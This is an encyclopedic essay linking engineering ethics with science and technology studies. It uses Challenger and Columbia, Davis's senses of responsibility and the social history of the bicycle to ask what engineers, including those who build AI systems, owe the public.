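# Science and technology studies in engineering ethics, and the responsibilities of engineers who build AI

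## Engineering ethics and science and technology studies: the question between them

Engineering ethics is the study and teaching of what engineers owe the public, clients, employers and one another. Science and technology studies (STS) examines how people make and use science and technology, and how both depend on society and change it. The two fields developed separately, but since the 2000s some ethicists have argued that STS findings about how technologies are made change what engineers are responsible for. Some now apply this argument to the people who build artificial intelligence (AI).

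### Codes, cases and what they leave out

Courses in engineering ethics usually start from a professional code. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American body, adopted its current code in 1964 and has revised it often since. The first canon of its *Code of Ethics for Engineers* requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". Other canons require them to work only within their competence and to be truthful in public statements. NSPE reviewed the codes of engineering societies and found that most treat protecting public health and safety as the most fundamental obligation. Nearly all also address when an engineer should take concerns to the authorities, but only about a third offer guidance on sustainability or the environment.

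Teachers have supplemented the codes with cases, many of which concern one engineer's choice between an employer's wishes and the public's safety. A standard case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986 when the O-rings that sealed the joints of a booster rocket failed. Ethicists have asked ever since whether engineers should have put human safety above the demands of the mission. Vermaas, Kroes and colleagues (2008), in *Philosophy and Design*, observe that such cases produced a literature defending whistle-blowing, in which engineers bypass their employer to make a danger known. They think the practice seemed to need a special defence because people had understood engineers' responsibilities so narrowly. In the older view, an engineer carries out a client's brief loyally and efficiently, and moral responsibility for the product passes to the client.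 Compared with that view, the duty to hold public safety paramount is already demanding.

*Microethics, Macroethics, and Professional Engineering Societies* (Herkert, 2004) distinguishes two kinds of engineering ethics. Microethics concerns individuals and relations inside the profession, such as whether an engineer may accept a supplier's gift. Macroethics concerns the profession's collective social responsibility and society's decisions about technology, such as what the law on product liability should be and what engineers as a body should say about it. Herkert finds that research and teaching have concentrated on microethics. The political philosopher Langdon Winner had made the same complaint in 1990 about courses built on individual dilemmas. He held that an engineer's obligations include working with others to define which choices about technology are crucial.

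The two levels are hard to separate in practice, as Herkert's main example shows. In 1990 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) adopted a code that pledges its members to support colleagues who follow it. Its ethics committee opened a telephone hotline in 1996, and engineers brought it cases of falsified quality tests and of design flaws that could endanger the public. The institute's executive committee suspended the hotline within a year, and later by-laws barred the ethics committee from advising individuals. Opponents of the hotline cited legal liability; Herkert also suspects the influence of employers, who often pay for their staff to take part in such societies. Whether to speak up is therefore an engineer's personal choice, but the consequences depend on decisions other people have already made.

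Herkert is more hopeful about engineering societies' public positions. Their early statements on sustainable development balanced economic growth against environmental protection but neglected the just distribution of resources. A declaration that several American societies prepared for the 2002 Johannesburg summit did include social sustainability. This was a real change in language, but a declaration requires much less of its signatories than a hotline does, and it is little evidence of what engineers then did at work.

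### Two views that STS scholars reject

STS became an explicit academic field in the United States in the 1960s, according to Cutcliffe, in *The Historical Emergence of STS as an Academic Field*. Part of it grew out of the history of science. The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society credits Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) with a large role, since it helped scholars to see scientific facts as products of investigations shaped by social conditions. Another part came from students and teachers who worried about where science and technology were taking society and founded university programmes to study the matter. Both origins are still visible in the field, which Jasanoff (2016), in *The Floating Ampersand*, describes as an amalgam of two lines of inquiry under one abbreviation, one into science and technology as social institutions in themselves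 and the other into their relations with institutions such as law. *Engineering ethics and STS subcultures* traces an activist tradition within the field that has long had ties to engineering ethics.

In the 1980s sociologists began studying machines with the methods they had used on scientific knowledge. That work produced what Braun and Kleba, writing with Richard Randell, give as the main tenet of STS, that social factors shape technology and engineering, which in turn shape society. They add that engineers are "tacit sociologists", since anyone who designs a device must assume something about the people who will use it.

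The tenet conflicts with technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society must adapt to it. Johnson's textbook *Introduction to Sociotechnical Computer Ethics* divides this view into two claims and rejects outright only the first, that technology develops independently of society. The US National Science Foundation receives more applications than it can pay for, so its large investment in nanotechnology left less money for other work. Standards for safety and fuel efficiency have also changed the design of cars. Nature limits what engineers can build, but more than one design is usually possible within those limits.

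The other claim is that a technology determines what a society is like once the society adopts it. In 1962, for example, the historian Lynn White famously argued that feudal society grew from the stirrup. More recently, people predicted that internet access would bring democracy to any country. Johnson largely agrees that technologies have a powerful influence on how people live, but notes that people also push back. Facebook once introduced Beacon, a feature that showed members' online purchases to their friends, and one man's network learned about a ring he had meant as a surprise for his wife. Members protested, and Facebook dismantled the feature.

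These examples are enough to show that technology does not follow a fixed path. But the pressure for change in them came from a funding agency, regulators and customers. None of them shows an engineer changing the course of a technology, and anyone developing an ethics for engineers needs to know whether engineers can.

STS scholars also reject the neutrality thesis, the view that a technology carries no values and that only its use is good or bad. Its popular form is the slogan "Guns don't kill people, people do." The thesis conflicts with determinism, since a device that fixed the character of a society could hardly be neutral towards it. Yet an engineer can use either view as an excuse, arguing from determinism that nobody chose the outcome or from neutrality that the user did.

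Winner's 1986 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* is the best-known attack on the idea that technology is neutral. Winner argued that some technologies need particular forms of authority to work. Nuclear power requires a hierarchy of experts with someone in charge, whereas the owner of a windmill can decide alone how to run it. Winner also wrote about Robert Moses, who planned the parkways of Long Island, New York, with bridges too low for buses to pass under. Poor New Yorkers, many of them Black, had no cars and so could not easily reach the beaches. Johnson acknowledges that other scholars have challenged Winner's account of what Moses intended, but considers the effect more important than the motive. The low bridges, the tall buses and the distribution of car ownership together kept people away from the beaches.

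A defender of neutrality can reply that the same bridge would exclude nobody if buses were lower or everyone had a car, so the bias was never in the bridge. Johnson agrees that the bridge alone did not exclude anyone, but concludes that it is a mistake to judge the bridge alone. Their disagreement therefore depends largely on what one counts as the technology.

### Answering for the past and seeing to the future

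People arguing about engineers often switch between two meanings of "responsibility". Backward-looking responsibility means answering for what has happened, while forward-looking responsibility means having a task or duty to carry out. After the loss of Challenger, people asked who should answer for the failed seals. Before the launch, certain engineers and managers had a duty to make sure the seals would hold.

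An engineer who takes over the care of a dam that someone else built badly has a duty to make it safe but is not to blame for its condition. *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering*, a chapter in the same volume as Herkert's paper, places more weight on the future, basing moral responsibility on ends to be achieved rather than acts to be performed. The textbook chapter *Ethics & Professional Responsibility* identifies at least four meanings of responsibility that matter to engineers, and the philosopher Michael Davis has classified the term's senses further.

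The quarrel over STS depends greatly on whether responsibility means blame for past actions or duties about future ones. Evidence that funders, regulators and users all helped shape a design may reduce the blame on its engineers. It may also add to their duties, because it shows that the design could have been different and that there were more people to consult.

### Johnson and Wetmore's three ideas

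Johnson and Wetmore (2008), in *STS and Ethics*, made the proposal that brings the fields together. Engineering ethicists, they observed, had assumed that technology stands apart from its social context and that technological practice is free of social, political and cultural values. The context that ethicists did discuss was mainly business. In place of these assumptions, as Vermaas and colleagues summarise the chapter, Johnson and Wetmore put three ideas from STS:

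- Technology and society determine each other, so that only a weak form of technological determinism survives.
- Every technology is sociotechnical: people and social arrangements belong to it along with the hardware.
- Technical expertise does not derive from value-free knowledge alone, because social factors partly make it what it is.

Vermaas and colleagues also describe a case to which these ideas can be applied. A traffic engineer expertly designs a street junction that carries the required flow of cars, but gives no thought to pedestrians, the natural environment or the pattern of urban growth, because the client's brief did not mention them. If the junction met every safety standard and nobody took a bribe, the teacher of a conventional engineering ethics course would find little to discuss.

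Another idea is that technology and society shape each other. A junction built for cars makes driving easier and walking less pleasant. Some people who used to walk will drive, shops may move to where drivers can park, and in ten years the city may ask for a bigger junction. The "required flow" in the brief is then partly a result of earlier junctions. An engineer who understands this might owe the client a forecast of how the design will change the traffic, as well as a design for current traffic. Society also shapes technology. Vermaas and colleagues point out that almost every building in the United States has its own heating and air conditioning, while many European cities run district systems that waste less fuel. They trace the difference to traditions about property and public services rather than to engineering criteria.

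If every technology is sociotechnical, engineers must examine more than the hardware. Traffic moves safely only when drivers know the rules, police enforce them and a city department keeps the lights working. When part of such a system fails, even sound hardware may be useless. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, civil aviation temporarily collapsed even though the aircraft and airports were still there, partly because aircraft insurance had stopped functioning. A Swedish campaign to replace oil heating failed because the wood-pellet stoves and furnaces that engineers designed for government and industry clashed with householders' ideas of home, of private and public space, and of what belonged to men and to women. On this view, a traffic engineer should ask who will cross the road and how, and whether the city can maintain what it is buying.

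The idea about expertise makes a less obvious contribution. Traffic engineers may measure the success of a junction in vehicles per hour. If they counted people instead, a full bus would count for far more than a car with one driver, and a different layout would be rated efficient. Both calculations are correct, so somebody had to choose between the measures, but an engineer trained to treat one as the standard method may never have noticed a choice. The added duty would be to state the assumption openly, so that bus passengers can dispute it.

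In the textbook, Johnson gives a parallel list of three mistakes to avoid: determinism, neutrality, and the belief that technologies are merely material objects. The list matches the joint proposal on mutual shaping and sociotechnical systems but differs on neutrality. The textbook places values in the technology, whereas the 2008 chapter places social factors in the expertise of the people who make it. According to Vermaas and colleagues, ethicists can criticise neutrality by combining the chapter's ideas. The difference matters for the argument because an engineer could grant that social factors helped to form traffic engineering and still deny that a particular junction favours anybody. Showing that it does would take evidence about the junction itself.

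None of these steps from fact to duty is automatic, and critics charge that STS supplies no norms for taking them. A wider view of a problem also doesn't give engineers the authority to act on it. Vermaas and colleagues grant that many engineers will choose to carry on as before, but they think some problems are too large to leave engineers that choice. They argue that after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, it would have been irresponsible for engineers to rebuild the levees of New Orleans exactly as they were, or to leave the whole decision to politicians without the relevant training. Their case that engineers had to be involved is persuasive, since someone had to tell the city what was possible. But the example doesn't settle how much of the decision belonged to engineers and how much to the people who live in New Orleans and those they elect.

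There is also a historical reason for caution. Wang, Care and colleagues (2026), in *A History of Fabrication and Action*, recall that reformers in the 1960s were already telling engineers that they made the technological world and were therefore responsible for its crises. They think half a century of such appeals has achieved far too little. They blame an image of the engineer that goes back to Aristotle's craftsmen, who made things for purposes that other people set. Engineers who accept that image accept the responsibility without gaining any say over the purposes. Their evidence that the appeals failed is their own experience in environmental engineering and the inadequate response to climate change, which has many causes besides engineers' self-image. Their point about purposes is stronger than that evidence, because a longer list of duties does little to help engineers who cannot change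 what they are asked to build.

### Engineers without a licence

The people who do the engineering in AI collect and label data, train and evaluate models, integrate them into products, and deploy and maintain the result. Most of them hold no engineering licence, so no licensing board can stop them from practising, and a society's code binds them only if they join the society. *Ethics & Professional Responsibility* nevertheless assigns computer scientists the same core commitment as engineers, to protect and promote the welfare of the public.

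Their work also spreads the knowledge that such a commitment depends on across many people. Johnson describes what it takes, besides code, for a firm to monitor its office staff by computer. The software's maker has to secure legal ownership, write documentation and find buyers. The buyer's supervisors have to learn to read the output, and the buyer may need a new policy and the workers' consent. Suppose the product also contains an AI model that scores each worker. The people who gathered the training data decided whose work the model learned from, and the evaluators decided which errors to look for. The engineer who connected the model to the product may not know much about either decision, and the supervisor who acts on a low score may never have met any of these people.

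If a good worker loses a job because of the score, each engineer can truthfully say that the other engineers, the employer who bought the system and the law that permitted it all played a part. Mutual shaping seems to support this defense because so many people contributed to the result, but it also seems to count against the engineers because someone at every stage could have done the work differently. If technology and society shape each other, what do engineers owe, and what are they responsible for?

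## The professional view: engineers answer for what they undertake

The engineers behind the worker-scoring system could each say truthfully that other people had helped to produce the result. Davis (2010), a philosopher at the Illinois Institute of Technology, argues in *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces* that such facts do not settle what an engineer is responsible for. The title comes from an old joke in which a farmer asks who is in the henhouse and a thief answers that there is nobody but the chickens.

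### Taking responsibility

Davis starts with the person who accepts responsibility, whereas people usually discuss it as something to assign to others. He thinks engineers have acquired most of their responsibilities by voluntary acts, so their responsibility is largely "what, as a profession, they make it". Anybody can still undertake to answer for a failure, even if facts about a technology or an organisation explain why it happened.

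Another joke explains why anyone would volunteer. During the French Revolution, a guillotine jams twice, and each time the executioner lets the condemned person go. An engineer, who is next, looks up at the blade and shouts that he thinks he sees the problem. He had no part in building the machine and could have kept quiet without blame. Speaking up was probably unwise, but most people would trust him with their machinery. Davis thinks engineers as a group have gained a well-paid occupation by earning that kind of trust.

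Engineers take on obligations together through a code of ethics. In *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992) treat a code as a contract between professionals. Without one, they argue, an engineer whose employer wanted something profitable but dangerous could object only as a private person, and the employer could treat her scruples as a defect and hire someone without them. If engineers generally put public safety first, she can refuse as an engineer and expect her colleagues to refuse too.

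Engineers don't have to sign this contract to be bound by it. *Engineering and ethics* (1998), an article in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy also by Davis, gives the profession's reply to an engineer who never promised to follow the code: "You committed yourself to the code when you claimed to be an engineer." Luegenbiehl and Davis compare this to an obligation that the law infers from fairness when someone has accepted a benefit. That seems reasonable for people who benefit from the title of engineer, although it means that they choose the occupation but not its terms. However, a code that everyone ignored would be like the rules of a game that nobody plays, so a code binds in this way only while engineers generally follow it.

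A profession that defines its own responsibilities could require little of its members. In 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers made the client's or employer's interests an engineer's first professional obligation. Its members owed the public little beyond accurate information. Davis takes no position on whether engineers have taken on too much responsibility or too little. Luegenbiehl and Davis think rational engineers would not support an immoral provision, but the 1912 code was narrow rather than grossly immoral. A critic who calls it too narrow needs a standard that the profession did not set.

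### Nine senses of one word

Davis distinguishes nine senses of "responsibility". A footbridge can illustrate all of them.

| Sense | Example |
|---|---|
| Simple causation | A corroded bolt was responsible for the collapse. |
| Faulty causation | The designer was responsible, because he skipped a load calculation. |
| Good causation | The inspector who spotted a crack was responsible for saving another bridge. |
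| Competency | The inspector is a responsible engineer, careful and capable. |
| Power | She alone can interpret the vibration data, and that skill gives her a responsibility to look at them. |
| Office | She is the engineer responsible for the bridge, the person in charge. |
| Domain of tasks | Checking the welds is one of her responsibilities. |
| Liability | The builder is responsible for the damage and must pay for repairs. |
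| Accountability | The designer is responsible to the inquiry and must explain the design. |

Complexity does not affect most of these. If forty people worked on the bridge, each still contributed something, whether or not anyone can trace it. Somebody is still in charge, and somebody still has the job of checking the welds. Davis thinks only liability and accountability seem threatened. The worry is that engineers may do great harm through a complex technology without being at fault, and so have nothing to pay for or explain.

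The law already holds some people liable without fault. Under strict liability, a person who caused harm must pay for it even if they weren't at fault. An employer can be liable for an employee's fault, and a guarantor can be liable because of a contract alone. These examples show that the idea of answering for harm without fault is coherent, though they don't prove that engineers morally ought to do so. Anyone who wants to excuse engineers who weren't at fault needs a moral argument and can't rely on the meaning of "responsibility."

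Davis also counts liability and accountability among the forward-looking senses of responsibility, because each gives a person something to do, such as apologising, compensating or explaining. Many writers would class both as backward-looking. His classification helps explain why he can concede a good deal about blame without giving up much of his position.

### Reasons rather than requirements

Philosophers commonly say that someone can be held morally liable for an outcome only if they caused it, were rational, had a choice and knew what might happen. Davis accepts that all four conditions matter but denies that any is necessary. He treats each as a reason for holding that person liable. The case is stronger when more of them are present, but sometimes one is enough.

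His counterexample on cause is a bystander who could easily save a drowning child and does nothing. People hold the bystander responsible for the death, although the child would have died even if the bystander had not been there. On rationality, he recalls reproaching his four-year-old son for breaking a promise. The boy responded with excuses or apologies, as a responsible person would, but his father still trusted the dog more on matters of safety.

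Davis describes a careful, sober driver who is keeping to the speed limit when a cat runs out from between parked cars. The driver brakes at once but still kills it. He had no choice and could not have known the cat was there. Davis nevertheless thinks he should stop, see whether he can do anything for the cat and perhaps call the police. A driver who felt no such obligation would be a morally worse person than one who did.

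Critics may say that the driver has no more duty to help than any passer-by. Davis replies that duties to aid usually concern serious danger to others, whereas here the driver is mostly cleaning up a mess. A simpler test is to imagine a pedestrian at the scene. The pedestrian and the driver might both owe the cat something, but most people would expect more of the driver, and the argument depends only on that difference. Intuitions vary, however. A colleague told Davis that people raised in the countryside feel this obligation much less, and Davis asks whether anyone would stop for a rat.

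In the cat example, the driver owes the owner help and perhaps an explanation, but nobody thinks he deserves punishment. Engineers similarly owe it to others to investigate a failure, report what happened and prevent it from happening again, and they can begin before anyone knows who was at fault. Davis thinks that engineers, as engineers, care least about blame. The families of people who died on a footbridge may care about it a great deal, and the example doesn't help determine who is to blame for those deaths.

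### Two readings of Challenger

In the standard account of the Challenger launch, engineers took responsibility and managers overruled them. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, worried that cold would stiffen the O-rings. The worst erosion so far had followed the coldest launch, and they had almost no test data below 40°F. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they advised against launching below 53°F, and the temperature at lift-off was 36°F.

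Luegenbiehl and Davis focus on Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering. On the evening of 27 January 1986, he agreed with his engineers' unanimous recommendation not to launch. NASA objected, and Lund's boss, Jerald Mason, asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer. Lund changed his mind, and the shuttle broke apart the next morning. They judge that he let down the engineers who had built up a practice of saying no. He could have answered that a company wanting a vice-president who thought like a manager should not have hired an engineer.

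Even here the codes gave him incomplete guidance. They protected "the public", and it was unclear whether that included the astronauts, who worked for Thiokol's client. Luegenbiehl and Davis argue that "the public" cannot mean everyone, because few dangers threaten everybody equally, or anyone at all, because engineers could then build no aircraft or tunnels. Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, stresses that nobody had told the crew about the trouble with the O-rings. The astronauts therefore depended on the engineers' judgement as much as any member of the public did.

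In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) describes how she chose the Challenger launch as a likely example of misconduct by an organisation, and how the records changed her mind. The presidential commission that investigated the accident had left more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews. She closely studied the three most controversial alleged rule violations and found that the managers had followed NASA's rules in all three.

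Much of the confusion came from NASA's vocabulary. After serious O-ring damage in 1985, managers imposed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, then waived it before each later flight leading up to Challenger. At NASA, a constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was a signed record that engineers had completed it and that NASA was allowing an exception. Members of the commission, however, thought the managers had ignored a ban.

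The larger pattern went back to 1977. When engineers found an anomaly in the joint, they first treated it as a sign of danger, then analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. After the next successful flight, they used that conclusion as a precedent for judging further damage. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. The steps amounted to "an incremental descent into poor judgment", though none of them looked reckless to the people who took them.

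Budget cuts and a crowded schedule kept the process going, because engineers expected to trade safety against cost and time. Less information also reached the higher levels of the review before each flight. At the lowest level, engineers argued for a day over thick packets of charts, while reviewers at the top level received two pages and spent ten minutes on them.

Vaughan also disputes the picture of good engineers and bad managers. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who later opposed the launch most vigorously, had agreed until then that the boosters were an acceptable risk. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference on the eve of the launch, and the commission called the seven who had opposed launching to testify but none who had favoured it. This is hard to reconcile with the standard account, in which the engineers opposed the launch unanimously, though the two versions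 may describe different groups of engineers.

Her explanation gained support when the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, reports that insulating foam had struck the shuttle on every mission and that NASA had repeatedly classed the problem as an acceptable risk. The pattern had persisted since 1986 even though the people had changed, which is good evidence that some of its causes lay in the organisation.

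### Does Vaughan's account excuse anyone?

Allinson accuses Vaughan of relieving everyone of responsibility. He quotes her judgement that "it is unlikely that the decision they reached could have been otherwise" and objects that this treats trained professionals as cogs. In his view they had choices throughout. NASA had picked Thiokol's joint design although it ranked lowest of four on engineering grounds. The night before the launch, middle managers did not tell their seniors how strongly the engineers objected, and the seniors later testified that they would have stopped the launch had they known. Vaughan points out that no rule obliged the managers to pass this on. Allinson answers that urgent conditions sometimes call for breaking rules.

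He also draws on the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission. NASA had been reassured that the erosion went only a third of the way through the O-ring, which seemed to leave a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. Nobody designed the beam to crack, so the crack shows that the design has failed and there is no safety factor. This is the most damaging objection because an engineer could have made it without hindsight, as soon as the first damaged O-ring came back.

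Boisjoly, who had fought the launch, objected to the idea that culture had determined the outcome. After reading Vaughan's manuscript, he told her, "You make us sound like puppets." In *Professional Responsibility and Conduct*, he endorsed an older engineer's advice that the profession's responsibility goes far beyond building machines and systems.

There are good replies to Allinson on Vaughan's behalf. Even if a different decision was unlikely, it was still possible. She denies that the managers knowingly gambled with lives, but people can be at fault for a mistake as well as for misconduct. Her account also extends the inquiry to the White House and congressional officials who cut NASA's budget and the agency leaders who sped up its launches. The participants who read her draft did not take it as a pardon, and many felt renewed grief and responsibility and wished they had acted differently.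 Still, Vaughan herself describes the explanation as deterministic, so Allinson's objection has a basis in her own work.

The nine senses help to show what Vaughan's evidence changes and what it doesn't. Her evidence greatly weakens the charge that managers knowingly broke the rules. Managers still had a duty to explain the decision, and engineers still had the task of making the joint safe. Feynman's point suggests that both groups reasoned badly. Vaughan and the professional view are compatible on these points.

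Her study is a stronger challenge to the advice to think like an engineer, because NASA came to accept the erosion through years of thinking that way. Many of the managers were engineers too. Davis (2024), in *Learning to Teach Engineering Ethics*, recalls interviews with thirty engineers and thirty managers in which engineers seemed to have the final word on safety at every company. That is reassuring if the engineers' standards are sound, but at NASA the standards had slipped. A defender of the professional view can cite another standard that Davis finds in engineering practice, which is that engineers tolerate a first mistake made with reasonable care but not a repetition of it. By that measure the loss of Columbia was less excusable than the loss of Challenger. But the standard works only once people have recognised the mistake, and normalisation makes that hard.

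### Codes for people without licences

Two large professional societies have codes that cover much of the work of building AI. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) revised its code in 2018. Members must treat the public good as the central concern of their work and evaluate systems thoroughly, taking extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning. If a system's future risks can't be reliably predicted, members should keep reassessing them while the system is in use, or not deploy it. The IEEE code, revised in 2020, puts the public's safety first, as the NSPE's does, and requires members to disclose dangers promptly. Members should also help society understand what new technologies, including intelligent systems, can do and what effects they may have.

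These are substantial duties, and the ACM's provision on reassessment seems to suit AI models well, since users keep finding new uses for them. But NASA's engineers also reassessed the O-rings after each flight, and each review made the next acceptance easier. Reassessment protects people only if the reviewers keep applying the original standard. A team that evaluates each new model against its predecessor could approve a long series of small increases in risk without asking whether it would have accepted the total.

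Like people who build AI, most engineers have no licence. Luegenbiehl and Davis observe that professional societies seldom expel or even censure members who break their codes. Usually an offender risks only a bad conscience and the poor opinion of people who know what happened. The professional view therefore depends on people claiming to be engineers and generally behaving as the code requires, rather than on licensing.

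Both conditions are uncertain in AI. Some people who train models call themselves engineers, and others researchers or scientists. Davis mentions programmers who avoid engineers' responsibilities by claiming to be artists. A data scientist who has never claimed the title of engineer can fairly ask why an engineering code should bind her, although ordinary morality still does. And an engineer who refuses to release a model she considers unsafe needs colleagues who would refuse as well. Without them, the code protects her much less than the argument implies.

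### A draft code for AI safety research

A field can also set new standards for itself. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes a code of eight principles about the evidence researchers should offer when they make claims about safety. Alignment research tries to keep the aims and behaviour of highly capable systems compatible with human values. Most AI research shows what a system can do on average, but safety researchers have to show what it will not do, even in rare cases and when someone is trying to make it misbehave. The 0.1 per cent of cases a system gets wrong therefore matter more to them than the 99.9 per cent it gets right.

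The code would require independent verification and a structured account of uncertainty, among other things. Journals, funders and laboratories could score research against it. Four levels of disclosure would let researchers withhold dangerous or commercially confidential details. The code's purpose is to let outsiders inspect and contest the evidence, and it would not certify any system as safe.

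Navaie examined ten alignment papers to see how far current practice falls short. Nine discussed their limitations in substance, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. Navaie calculates that the true share with such a check is unlikely to exceed 28 per cent and concludes that the practice can't be common. This inference is weaker than it looks because one person coded the papers, the upper limit holds only if those ten represent the field, and a paper can't cite a replication done after its publication. In a separate trial on eight papers, raters agreed well (κ = 0.79, where 1 is perfect). That suggests people can apply the scoring consistently, but not that research done under the code would make AI safer.

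In Davis's terms, this code is an offer rather than an undertaking, because one author drafted it and its duties become the field's only when researchers take them on. The obstacle, as Navaie recognizes, is that a laboratory that adopts the code alone takes on burdens its rivals avoid. A contract between professionals is meant to solve this problem, but it works only if enough of them join.

Independent verification would also have to be more thorough than it was at NASA. Outside safety regulators inspected the shuttle programme only occasionally, and Vaughan found that they learned of a problem only if NASA's own engineers already considered it serious. An auditor who saw only the risks an AI laboratory had flagged would be in the same position.

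## Social shaping: designs could have been otherwise

Engineers who follow a professional code know what to do about a danger once someone has recognised it, but they get less help in deciding whose problems a design should solve. Scholars of the social shaping of technology study how people have made that decision. They hold that social choices, interests and institutions influence the content of a technology as well as its uses.

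In a 1996 review, Robin Williams and David Edge called this research a "broad church". Its researchers use several methods but share an opposition to technological determinism. In *Introductory essay*, the opening chapter of a collection first published in 1985, MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) object above all to determinism's effect on politics. They argue that people who believe technology changes by itself, or simply follows science, ask how to adapt to it and stop asking how to shape it, so a large part of life drops out of public debate.

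### What science and earlier machines leave open

That complaint matters only if engineers have choices to make. MacKenzie and Wajcman reject one argument that they don't, which is that technology is applied science, with scientists discovering facts and engineers working out what follows from them. They reply that the watermill, the spinning wheel and even the steam engine owed little to the science of their day. Engineers have relied on science far more since the later nineteenth century, but they use it to help with problems they already have, such as how to build a sound bridge where people need to cross a river.

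The other argument is that existing technology determines what comes next. In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas asked, "Given the boat and the steam engine, is not the steamboat inevitable?" Their main evidence was that several people had often made the same invention independently. MacKenzie and Wajcman answer that inventions that look the same often differ in important ways. They accept much of the argument, though. Thomas Edison worked mostly by patiently modifying existing devices, and after the Second World War both American and Soviet engineers modelled their ballistic missiles on the German V-2. But engineers can build on a model in more than one way, so they still have decisions to make.

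This reply is convincing, though limited. Perhaps somebody was bound to build a steamboat, but it doesn't follow that the boat had to be as fast as it was, or its boiler as dangerous. Historians have to work out how much freedom the builders had in a given case, and they have argued most about the bicycle.

### The bicycle in four steps

The best-known method in this research is the social construction of technology, which Pinch and Bijker adapted from the sociology of science in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984). Sociologists had begun to look for the social causes of true beliefs, such as physicists' belief in X-rays, in the same way as for false ones, such as the belief in N-rays. Pinch and Bijker likewise treat successful and failed machines alike. A historian who uses their method can't explain a bicycle's success by saying that it worked, because people disagreed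 about what a bicycle was supposed to do.

In the 1880s, nobody could have seen which designs would lead to the modern bicycle. Makers were selling safer variants of the high-wheeled Ordinary, or penny-farthing, while Lawson's Bicyclette, which looks like the modern bicycle's ancestor because of its low front wheel and rear chain drive, failed commercially. Yet the familiar history runs in a line from the early boneshaker through the Ordinary to the modern bicycle, and treats other models as amusing mistakes.

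The first step is to find the relevant social groups, which are sets of people who give the artefact the same meaning. The typical rider of a high-wheeler was a young man "of means and nerve" who rode for sport. Groups that didn't ride bicycles, or even like them, can also be relevant, so Pinch and Bijker include the anti-cyclists, who threw stones at riders and pushed sticks into their wheels. They also separate women from other cyclists, because the machine meant something different to them. In 1885 a magazine reassured a young woman that "the mere fact of riding a bicycle is not in itself sinful", and said it might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church.

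The next step is to record the problems that each group sees. Sporting riders wanted speed, while other people wanted a machine they wouldn't fall off. Women also had trouble riding a high-wheeler in a skirt. An engineer could solve that problem by lowering the wheel, but it would also have disappeared if people had accepted women in trousers. Pinch and Bijker therefore count changes in law and morals, as well as changes to the machine, as possible solutions.

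The next idea is interpretive flexibility, which means that different groups can see one artefact as different things with different problems. The air tyre is their best example. John Dunlop and its other promoters offered it as a cure for vibration, which was severe on bicycles with small wheels. Some engineers thought it would make those bicycles slip even more on muddy roads. A reviewer at the Stanley Exhibition of Cycles doubted that riders could keep the tyres inflated, and thought the tyres' ugliness alone would keep them out of general use. Sporting cyclists, who rode high-wheelers, didn't regard vibration as a problem.

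The last step is to trace closure, the point at which rival meanings fade and people take one design for granted. For the air tyre this happened on the racetrack. Spectators laughed at the first racing bicycle with air tyres until it beat everything else. Handicappers soon had to give high-wheelers a considerable start, and before long every serious racer used air tyres. The tyre had become the answer to a different problem, how to go as fast as possible, without its promoters having persuaded sporting cyclists to care about vibration. Pinch and Bijker call this closure by redefinition of the problem.

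They contrast it with rhetorical closure, in which someone simply declares the problem solved. An advertisement for the Facile, a smaller high-wheeler, promised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position made it dangerous.

According to Pinch and Bijker, the invention of the safety bicycle took nineteen years, from 1879 to 1898. At the start, people saw a wide variety of bicycles and tricycles. By the end, "safety bicycle" meant a machine with low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres, and people took those features for granted.

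People stop noticing a design once they take it for granted. Bijker (1990), in *Do not despair*, recalls driving with Pinch along a double-deck freeway in Oakland, California, on 16 October 1989 and paying no attention to its pillars. The next day, an earthquake brought down much of the structure, and the pillars became a public issue. Closure can also be reversed slowly. Rosen (2002) observes that as cars spread and towns adapted to them, people came to see the bicycle as sports equipment or a child's toy rather than a means of transport.

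One objection to the story of the tyre is that bicycles with air tyres really were faster, regardless of how any group interpreted them. Pinch and Bijker can accept this. They argue that people chose speed as the test and a smooth track as the place to measure it, and that nothing in nature required either choice.

Pinch and Bijker explain how racing won over sporting cyclists and the general public, but not how the sceptical engineers came to accept the tyre, which is a more serious weakness for anyone interested in engineers. They illustrate the engineers' disagreement with published comments and with what they imagine interviews in 1890 would have revealed. The cycling historian Nick Clayton has also disputed the accuracy of their account. The case is good evidence that buyers and racers helped select the design, but much weaker evidence about what the designers could have done.

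### From alternatives to a duty

Pinch and Bijker wanted to explain the bicycle, and anyone who wants to draw an engineer's duty from their history has to add something to it. The argument could go like this:

1. When engineers settled on a design, at least one practicable alternative existed.
2. The design they chose solved some people's problems and left other people with a cost or a danger.
3. Anyone who imposes a cost on some people for the benefit of others owes them a justification.
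4. So the engineers, along with anyone who made the choice with them, owe a justification to the people whose problem they did not choose.

Historians and sociologists can supply evidence for the first two steps. The third is a moral principle, which their evidence alone cannot establish. The principle is modest, and many moral theories would support some form of it, but a person who rejected it could accept all of Pinch and Bijker's findings and still deny the conclusion.

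The argument also covers fewer cases than it may seem to. Disappointing a group is different from burdening it. The anti-cyclists disliked every bicycle, and it is hard to see what the designer of any particular one owed them beyond a bell and good brakes. A designer who owes people a justification also hasn't necessarily wronged them, since there may be a good justification. For example, the maker of a racing bicycle could tell a nervous rider that other shops sold tricycles.

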